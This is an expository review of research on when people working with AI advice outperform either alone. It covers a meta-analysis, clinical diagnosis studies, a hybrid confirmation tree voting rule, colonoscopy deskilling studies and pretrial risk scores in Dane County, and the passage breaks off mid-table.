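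## What 106 pooled experiments say about people working with AI

AI advice did not make the radiologists in the X-ray experiment more accurate on average, but it made people judging Wikipedia statements about six percentage points more accurate. A *meta-analysis*, which pools the results of many experiments, can show which result is more typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of them did better alone.

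### The pooled results

The experiments used different measures of performance, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to an *effect size* called Hedges' g:

g = (average score together − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of scores

The full formula also corrects for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Suppose accuracy varies between participants with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the AI alone is right 80% of the time and people with the AI are right 77.7% of the time, g is −0.23.

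Many experiments tested several versions of a system or used several measures, so the review has 370 effect sizes. The first column of results below shows complementarity and the second shows augmentation.

| Group (number of effect sizes) | Together against the better of the two | Together against person alone | Together against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (370) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
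| AI better alone (249) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| Person better alone (121) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |
| Decision tasks (336) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) | 0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) |
| Creation tasks (34) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) | 1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) |

*Hedges' g with 95% confidence intervals.*

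People working with AI did slightly better than the AI alone, though the interval includes zero. The overall figure of −0.23 therefore does not mean that replacing people with AI would have improved results. To beat the combination, an organisation would have had to know in advance which tasks were done better by the AI and which by people.

The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the two together outperformed either one alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, though still much better than the person alone.

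The results also differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between two types of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a set of options or gave a number, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. In creation tasks, which had open-ended answers such as a text, it did better, but with only 34 effect sizes the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But the AI alone also seems to have been weaker in the creation tasks, where the combination beat it by 1.07, so the type of task and the difference in ability may partly be the same effect.

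Explanations of the AI's output and displays of its confidence, both popular design features, had no significant effect on complementarity. The pooled effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them.

### Hotel reviews and bird photographs

Vaccaro and colleagues use an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong as an example of how much the task can matter. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews in one task and classified images of birds in another. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

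| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on the bird task, but not on the review task. A developer who tested only the AI would have missed this difference, because the AI alone performed equally well on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

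A rough calculation supports this. Assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's and that the final answer is always one of their two answers. Only disagreements then matter:

| Share of cases | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40% | 59% |
| Only the person right | 15% | 22% |
| Only the AI right | 33% | 14% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 5% |

With the hotel reviews, always siding with the AI would have settled 69% of disagreements correctly, but the participants' results imply that they got only about 60% right. With the birds, participants would have been right in 61% of disagreements if they had always kept their own answer, and they were actually right in about 86%.

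The participants may also have had little to contribute on hotel reviews. Their accuracy of 55% was barely better than chance, so most of their disagreements with the AI would have been guesses.

### What the experiments leave out

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 paper, cites the results of these experiments but warns that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that classify things. The effect on complementarity rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, which might have been a sign of progress.

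The trend does not seem to have continued. *AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI, in 420 almost entirely different papers. Augmentation is 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and complementarity is −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a test of the AI alone, which is needed to measure complementarity.

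Another limitation is that experimenters chose the tasks, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. The 2024 review also did not record whether participants had private information. In tasks like the hotel reviews and the birds, the person and the AI judge the same material, whereas a physician may also have learned something from talking to the patient. The pooled average is therefore weak evidence about cases where people know something the model does not.

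Participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Researchers told participants the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 papers.

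A lack of feedback may explain why explanations seemed useless. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, the effect on complementarity was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When participants got both, it was 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No study directly compared giving feedback with withholding it, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Feedback also has to be informative. The physicians in the drug experiment described earlier saw every patient's result and still believed a false label.

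The complementarity results vary widely, and an estimated 98% of that variation reflects something other than sampling error. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% of the effects were positive even though the average was negative, so the average can't predict whether a particular hospital will achieve complementarity. The augmentation figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published.

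### When complementarity is possible

Researchers have proposed theories to explain this variation. For complementarity, the person and the AI must make different errors, and there must be some way to tell which is right when they disagree.

In the breast screening example, the reader and the software each missed 20% of cancers, and both missed the same 4% when their errors were independent. Always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would therefore raise detection by 16 percentage points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would raise detection by only 3.2 points.

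A person and an AI make different errors when they have different information or abilities. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* describes a 2022 proof by Donahue and colleagues for systems whose error rate on each type of case lies between the person's and the AI's. Such a system cannot achieve complementarity if either party is at least as good as the other on every type of case, not just on average. The paper also reports their finding that complementarity is impossible if neither party's error rate varies between types.

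The second requirement is knowing whose answer to trust. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine two answers using each party's confidence. They argue that no such rule can achieve complementarity above some level of error correlation, because both parties are unsure in most of the disagreements that remain. The idea is plausible, but their formula for the threshold works only when accuracy is close to chance. For two parties who are each right 75% of the time, it gives a threshold of 2.25, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

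Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give conditions that an evaluator can check by counting. They assume at first that when person and AI agree, their shared answer stands. Complementarity then occurs exactly when both of these hold:

times the person rightly overrules the AI > times the person wrongly overrules it

times the person rightly switches to the AI's answer > times the person wrongly switches to it

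The first condition means that the pair beats the AI alone, and the second means that it beats the person alone. Only the comparison with the better of the two needs checking, because a pair that beats the better one also beats the other.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In the two below, radiologists used a simulated AI when classifying knee lesions on MRI scans, and endoscopists used a real AI when diagnosing bowel lesions from video.

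| Number of decisions | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 954 |
| Wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 251 |
| Rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| Wrongly switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| Both wrong at first, final answer right | 1 | 245 |
| Both right at first, final answer wrong | 11 | 173 |
| All decisions, including those not listed | 1,548 | 10,580 |
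| *Clinician alone correct* | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| *AI alone correct* | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| *Together correct* | 77.3% | 80.2% |

Clinicians sometimes changed their answer even when the AI agreed with it, so an exact count has to include the fifth and sixth rows. For the knee scans, clinicians corrected 202 + 1 = 203 of the AI's errors but rejected 238 + 11 = 249 of its correct answers, so they got 46 fewer cases right with the AI than the AI did alone. The endoscopists corrected 827 + 245 = 1,072 of their own errors and changed 540 + 173 = 713 of their own correct answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 359. They also got more cases right than the AI alone, so this was complementarity.

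Clinicians alone were better than the AI in three of the seven data sets, and in those three the pair did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was better and the pair did not beat it. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their own counts suggest a different explanation, that clinicians relied too little on the AI. In the four failures, clinicians kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. Asking clinicians to answer first may have encouraged this, since people can be reluctant to give up an answer they have already stated.

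### Stock orders from an algorithm, a language model and a person

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* tested a chain of three sources on a business task. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of up to three products, using real sales data from the clothing company H&M. They paid to store excess stock and lost sales when they ordered too little.

A conventional optimisation algorithm first calculated an order from past demand. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then received that recommendation with the product description and the date, and could change it. In the full chain, the participant saw both recommendations and the language model's reasoning, then placed the order. Scores are profits as a share of what the seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

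| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Algorithm, then person | 0.466 |
| Algorithm, then language model | 0.482 |
| Algorithm, then language model, then person | 0.534 |
| Algorithm, then language model, with the person giving general guidance | 0.464 |

As the first section noted, the full chain did about 10% better than the person or the language model, whichever did better with the algorithm's help. This complementarity disappeared in the last arrangement, which used the same three sources. There, participants could advise the language model every four periods but did not place orders.

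People helped most where the language model had missed something. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way. The language model sometimes followed the algorithm, while participants ordered more. In summer, participants ordered fewer blazers than the language model advised, and as autumn approached they ordered more than it advised. Participants had no private information about these products. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* concludes that people and the language model reasoned in similar ways but made some different mistakes.

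An average gain like this can arise even if nobody benefits from combining their own judgment with the AI's. Suppose two people score 0.40 and 0.60 alone and the AI scores 0.50. If the weaker person copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 0.50 and 0.60. Their average is now 0.55, higher than the 0.50 that the AI scores and that the two people average alone. But neither person scored higher than they would have by using only the better source, whether that was the AI or their own judgment.

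Nobody played the same product both with and without the language model, so the researchers could not check this directly. They compared the two groups instead. If 80% of people would score below some level using the better of their own judgement and the AI, and only 20% score below it using both, at least 60% must have gained from the combination. By this reasoning, they estimate that at least 30%, 36% and 60% of participants gained on the three products. The average individual gain was clearly above zero for only one of the three, so some participants probably did worse using both.

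This result is an exception to the usual pattern because the language model was slightly better than people who had only the algorithm. It comes from a voluntary game with three products and one model, and people might have less to correct with a stronger model.

### Whether complementarity is the right test

Vaccaro and colleagues defend complementarity as the test most people have in mind, since people would otherwise just use the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. They accept augmentation as the measure where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to the AI. However, a person can improve on that measure just by copying a better AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, from November 2026, checks for such copying by separating the problems the AI can solve alone from those it can't. It finds that people's final answers did not simply follow the AI's.

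Ferrario and colleagues, whose objections appear in the first section, argue that complementarity is a weak yes-or-no property of past results. Reliable decisions don't require it, since following an AI that makes no errors would be perfectly reliable even though nobody could improve on it. They would therefore weigh complementarity alongside evidence that the process meets the standards of its field and that the institution trains users, monitors results and manages software updates. This would help a patient or regulator decide whether to accept a conclusion, because knowing only that a team once beat its members is of little use to them.

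Ferrario has also proposed a much stricter test in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. It compares the human-AI pair with someone who always picks the better of their two answers in each case. If errors in the bird task were independent, that person would be right about 95% of the time, so the participants' 90% would fail. Anyone who only chooses between the two answers must fail, however well they choose. The test is useful for measuring how much people could gain by choosing better, but a hospital can't use it to decide between two ways of using an AI if both are bound to fail.

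The choice of test should depend on what the organisation is allowed to do. If the simulated AI in the knee study were a real product and a hospital could let it decide alone, keeping the radiologists would mean 46 fewer correct answers out of 1,548. A hospital that had to keep a radiologist in charge would get 15 more correct answers by adding the AI. It could get many more if its radiologists learned to recognise some of the 238 cases in which they wrongly overruled the AI.

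## AI as adviser compared with AI as an independent vote

When a dermatologist sees an AI's suggestion about whether a mole is cancerous and disagrees with it, the dermatologist has to work out which of them is wrong, usually from the same image the AI assessed. Even if the AI is right 80% of the time, that average doesn't show whether it is right about this mole.

Most designers have responded by changing how the AI's advice is presented, hoping that people will judge it better. A more radical response is independent aggregation, which hides the AI's answer from the person and uses a rule to combine the two judgements. In a comparison on ten datasets, hiding the answer led to more accurate decisions than showing it, but it took more human work and often did no better than the AI alone.

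### Attempts to improve the advice

Explaining the AI's answer, the obvious remedy, showed no benefit on average in the pooled experiments. One difficulty is that people can't easily tell which explanations help them. In an experiment reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain level. A simulated AI supported its answers with either pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants noticed more of the AI's errors with the pictures, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient list. In a separate test, 183 people who only had to predict the AI's answers for 24 plates preferred the pictures. A developer who chose an explanation by asking users could therefore pick the less useful one.

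Explanations also take effort to read. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. *Cognitive forcing* is meant to overcome this by making people think before they can use the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on about 200 online participants. The designs included having people answer first or wait before the AI's suggestion appeared. Overreliance was significantly lower than with simple explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

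Miller (2023) points out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven Decision Support* that cognitive forcing also did not significantly improve the participants' overall performance. People's reluctance to give up an answer they have already stated may explain this, since it makes them resist good advice as well as bad.

When a question has many possible answers, the AI can list several instead of giving only its best guess. For a rash with ten possible causes, it might list the two or three most likely, chosen so that such lists include the true cause 95% of the time. A long list suggests that the AI is unsure. Lists add little to yes-or-no decisions, because they contain either one answer, which is ordinary advice, or both, which only shows that the AI is unsure. Knowing that the AI is unsure could still be useful, since the radiologists in the X-ray experiment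 did better without its uncertain predictions.

Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, a design in which the software gives no recommendations. The physician names a suspected diagnosis and the software lists the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative the physician wants to consider. Without a recommendation, the physician can't accept or reject one without thinking. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore several options.

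The paper proposes the approach but does not show that it improves decisions. Miller mentions asking an audience of over 100 people whether they would prefer a friend who always gives an opinion or one who comments on their own ideas, and only three chose the first. This is weak evidence, because people in the experiments above often preferred the design that helped them less. The approach also can't help a physician who never thinks of the right diagnosis, unless the software suggests candidates.

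### The hybrid confirmation tree

All these designs require people to judge the AI's output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule that doesn't. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgement is final. For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person votes only when their vote can affect the result.

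Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary advice on ten existing datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. Four datasets are medical, with dermatologists assessing skin lesions and endoscopists assessing bowel lesions. In the other six, the participants were mostly members of the public, who judged online reviews, news headlines, possible deepfake videos and the likelihood that an offender would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people and used the judgements they had made without AI to calculate how often the tree would have been right.

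The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The interval includes zero for four of the individual datasets, so the evidence for an overall gain is much stronger than the evidence for a gain in every dataset.

### Why the tree did better than advice

The two methods differ only in how they settle disagreements between the person and the AI, which arose in about a third of cases. Out of every 100 cases, on average, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. When the AI's advice contradicted them, people rejected it 66% of the time if it was correct (underreliance) and adopted it 20% of the time if it was wrong (overreliance).

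A tie-breaker in the tree doesn't know the AI's answer but can still agree with it. Tie-breakers agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was correct and still 53% of the time when it was wrong.

| Per 100 cases | Right when the AI is right (21 disagreements) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 disagreements) | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
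| Tie-breaker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always siding with the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Tie-breakers were worse at catching the AI's errors, but they gained more by accepting its correct answers, because the AI was right in most disagreements. The difference of 3.5 cases per 100 is slightly below the measured gain because these rates are averages across very different datasets.

By the rough calculation in the last row of the table, the tie-breakers settled disagreements no better than always believing the AI would have. The tree did better than advice largely because it kept people from ignoring the AI, which was usually right.

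### The accuracy formulas

Let *P* be the accuracy of each person and *A* that of the AI, and suppose their errors are independent. The tree is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees with that one:

tree = P × A + P × (1 − A) × P + (1 − P) × A × P

For advice, let *h* be the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt and *f* the share of wrong opposing advice that they adopt:

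advice = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − f) + (1 − P) × A × h

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. With the average rates above, *h* is 0.34 and *f* is 0.20:

tree = 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%

advice = 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082 = 75.4%

People with advice therefore do better than they would alone but worse than the AI, which is the usual pattern in the pooled experiments. They would have to adopt 64% of correct advice, nearly twice the share they adopt now, to match the tree while rejecting 80% of wrong advice.

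People can fall short with advice because they are too reluctant to change their minds or because they can't tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues separate these faults with *signal detection theory*, a method for measuring how well someone picks out a signal from noise. The signal here is correct advice. They calculate:

discrimination = z(h) − z(f)

reluctance = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal (bell) curve. Discrimination is zero if people accept good and bad advice equally often, and reluctance is zero if they have no general leaning for or against the AI. At the average rates, discrimination is about 0.43, which is low, and reluctance is about 0.63.

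Fixing one fault at a time in the example shows how much each lowers accuracy. If people had no general reluctance to accept advice but were no better at telling good advice from bad, their accuracy would rise from 75% to 78%. With that same ability, they would do best by accepting nearly all the advice, which would bring them to only about 80%, the accuracy of the AI alone. Encouraging people to trust a good AI can therefore bring them up to its level but not well beyond it. Remedies for overreliance would take them further only if they do more than make people reject good and bad advice alike.

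Across 41 comparisons, which also covered advice with explanations and people of different ability, this model predicted the better method correctly in 37.

### Advice with explanations

Four of the datasets also included experiments in which the AI explained its answers, with 16 designs in all. Berger and colleagues report that the tree was more accurate in 11 designs, less accurate in three and about equal in two. They conclude that the tree is better in almost all practical applications with trained decision makers.

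The detailed results are less decisive, because the 95% interval excludes zero in only four of the 11 wins. Three of those four come from the hotel review task, in designs where participants saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's answer, so they provide little evidence about advice. The fourth is more relevant because it involved dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer. Explanations did not make them more accurate than plain advice did, while the tree was about three points better. The other seven wins are small, though all in the same direction.

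All three losses also come from the hotel reviews. There, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so the tie-breaker was close to a coin toss. The biggest loss, six points, was to a design that showed people the AI's answer along with its accuracy. When people are this weak at a task and the AI is strong, telling them the AI's track record can help more than adding a second person's opinion.

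### When the AI alone does better

The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. It therefore beats the AI alone if two people are right against a wrong AI more often than two people are wrong against a right one. With independent errors, that happens when:

(P / (1 − P))² > A / (1 − A)

For people who are right 70% of the time, the left side is about 5.4, so the tree improves on any AI that is less than about 84% accurate. With a 95% accurate AI, the same tree would be right only 89% of the time. Several of the AI systems in the ten datasets are old, including a small text classifier from 2019 and ChatGPT 3.5. Newer systems would more often be above the limit.

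Errors are also correlated in practice. The tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. If errors were independent, the two rates would be equal.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for correlated errors. The formula measures correlation with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, using invented but moderate kappas of 0.4 between the two people and 0.3 between the first person and the AI.

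| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 70% |
| Person with advice | 75% | 75% |
| AI alone | 80% | 80% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 83% | 76% |
| Cases that need a second person | 38% | 27% |

With correlation, the tree loses most of its lead over advice and does worse than the AI alone. The advice figure assumes that people still adopt and reject advice at the same rates, which may not be true.

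That paper's data match the calculation. In six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and world events, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. The tree therefore makes most sense where an organisation must keep people in the decision or has other reasons not to rely on the AI alone.

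Where it does apply, an organisation can adjust its mix of errors by changing the AI's threshold. If the AI flags every mole as suspicious, a patient is cleared only when both people judge the mole harmless. If it flags none, the patient gets a biopsy only when both people judge the mole suspicious. Thresholds between these extremes give a range of compromises, whereas a vote of three people gives only one.

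### Costs, and what the calculation leaves out

The tree needed a second person in 20% of cases for expert endoscopists and up to 49% for hotel reviews. On average across the ten datasets, that is about 34 extra judgements per 100 cases, or roughly eight for each additional correct decision. Advice involves only one person per case, so the tree used more human judgements than advice did. A fairer test would also give the advised person a colleague to consult in a third of cases. However, the tree would save work in a breast screening programme that already uses double reading.

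Who breaks the ties matters a great deal. In the five studies that tested the same people with and without AI, Berger and colleagues divided participants into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the tree and advice, in percentage points.

| First person | Weak tie-breaker | Middling tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
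| Middling | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

They suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, so that trainees handle routine cases and experts see only the disputed ones. The advice is sensible, but the gains in the last column are probably too large, because the same judgements were used both to select the top third and to break ties. Some dermatologists assessed only about 15 lesions, so luck would have helped put some of them in that group.

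Researchers assembled the tree afterwards from judgements that people had made for other purposes, so no one in these data worked in one. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might look more carefully or guess which answer the AI had given. The first person might take less care, knowing that a check would follow. A trial would have to measure both effects.

The advice figures have weaknesses too. In four of the ten datasets, different people judged with and without AI, so the researchers had to compare the groups to infer how often people changed their minds. In three others, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice on the same case, and answering first may have made them more reluctant to change their minds. The 34% and 80% rates are therefore not fixed features of how people use AI.

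The tree also gives each vote the same weight, whatever the voter knows. If the first physician has learned something from the patient that isn't in the file, the AI and a colleague who has read only the file could outvote him or her. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the first physician write down what the patient said before the case goes to the tie-breaker.

### Does working with AI weaken people's own skill?

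A rule that depends on people judging alone works only if they can still do so. Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without practice suggests that constant AI advice could weaken this ability, and a Polish study of colonoscopy seemed to confirm it. A standard measure of endoscopists' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

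Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

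| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex changed the result little. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They also suggest that earlier trials could have exaggerated the benefits of AI if their doctors had become worse at unaided examinations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one would have to check whether the doctors who did each trial's unaided examinations had used AI before.

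The study did not randomise patients between the two periods, and the software was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou notes that the study did not record how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which is consistent with part of the decline being a return to normal after an unusually good period.

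The last column of the table is another reason for caution. Examinations with the AI on found adenomas slightly less often than before, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, they should have found adenomas at least as often. A change in patients or workload would explain a fall in both columns, as would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

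A later trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

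The six experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Their adjusted odds of finding one after stopping were 0.93 times their odds before using it (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but its own uncertainty range, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with it. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. When they stopped using it, their rate was 36.3%, which was no better after adjustment than before they used the AI.

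The Norwegian design is stronger because it planned the comparison in advance and removed the AI completely. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the two studies used different software. A loss of skill therefore remains possible but unproven, at least over months. Neither study can show what happens to doctors who train and work with AI for ten years.

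If such a loss occurs, the hybrid confirmation tree should limit it, because the first person makes every judgement unaided. But hiding the AI's answer may not be enough to keep people attentive. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A hospital could check for this by randomly assigning cases to an AI or a human second reader, telling the first reader which to expect, and comparing the first reader's accuracy between the two groups.

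## Pretrial release decisions by judges with a risk score

From 2017 to 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly chose which bail hearings would include a computed risk score. The score moved judges' decisions slightly towards its recommendations, but researchers did not detect a gain in accuracy. Accuracy was difficult to compare because no one can observe how a person kept in jail would have behaved if released.

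### What the judge has, and what the score adds

At the first hearing after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the person may go home until trial, and on what conditions. In Dane County, this judge is a judicial officer called a commissioner. The judge knows the charge and the criminal record, has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, hears from both lawyers and sees the defendant. Imai (2025), in slides for the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, notes that the defence lawyer may describe the defendant's family and job. The score doesn't use these details, so they are the judge's private information.

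Judges mainly choose between a *signature bond*, which is a promise to return to court, and *cash bail*, which the defendant must deposit before leaving. This choice doesn't fully determine who goes free. Some defendants pay the bail and leave, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, wants them held.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives the judge one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violent crime. It adds up points, much like Burgess's parole tally of 1928, and doesn't count race or gender. For example, a 30-year-old gets 3 points towards the new-arrest score for having another charge pending, 1 for an earlier misdemeanour conviction and 1 for having missed court once in the past two years. These 5 points convert to a score of 4. A 22-year-old with the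 same record gets 2 more points for age, which raises the score to 5.

A second formula combines the scores with the county's policies to produce a recommendation. Judges may use the recommendation but need not follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

In May 2018, a commissioner had what he called a "close call" over a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. As PBS Wisconsin reports, the PSA recommended a signature bond without conditions, and the commissioner agreed. The man came to court in July with no new offences but missed his sentencing in October, so whether the decision looked right depended on when it was judged. Nobody can know what he would have done if the commissioner had set cash bail.

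### Selective labels and the simulated gains

A court sees reoffending only among the people it releases, and private information makes this problem of selective labels much worse. Suppose that 100 defendants look the same on paper. A judge learns at the hearing that 60 of them have a job and a family to return to, and releases those 60. Police rearrest 12 of them, or 20%. Suppose also that 20 of the other 40, or 50%, would have been rearrested if released, so the judge used the private information well. An evaluator who has only the paper records can't see this, and would predict a 20% rate for those 40 and conclude that the judge was too harsh.

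The Minneapolis Fed, in an account of the economist Albright's research on bail, points out that judges may be harsher because people can see when a release goes wrong but not when a detention was unnecessary.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around part of the problem by using the fact that some judges release more people than others despite getting similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. An algorithm can rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and an evaluator can treat the riskiest ten as detained. The court has records of how the remaining 80 behaved, so the evaluator can compare them with the strict judge's 80.

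In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that judges treat "noise" in a case as useful evidence. This resembles Meehl's finding that people can be good sources of information but poor at combining it.

These gains assume that the algorithm's ranking determines who goes to jail. In 2011, Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions but left the decisions to judges. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that missed court dates and new crimes also increased. By early 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020), which quotes Stevenson: "Judges were going back to their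 prior ways." The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that many judges ignore the recommendations.

Kentucky's experience shows that an estimate of what an algorithm could achieve alone is a poor forecast of what judges will achieve with it. It doesn't refute the simulation, because Kentucky used a simpler tool and never let it make the decision.

### The Dane County experiment

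In Dane County's trial, a computer calculated the PSA for every eligible case, but the judge and both lawyers received it in only a randomly chosen half of hearings. The other half formed a random comparison group without scores, which Kentucky lacked because it changed its law for the whole state at once. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data, which cover about 40% of all enrolled cases.

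| Decisions per 100 cases | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the formula recommended | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| Cash bail, as the formula recommended | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| Signature bond, against the recommendation | 20.7 | 17.1 |
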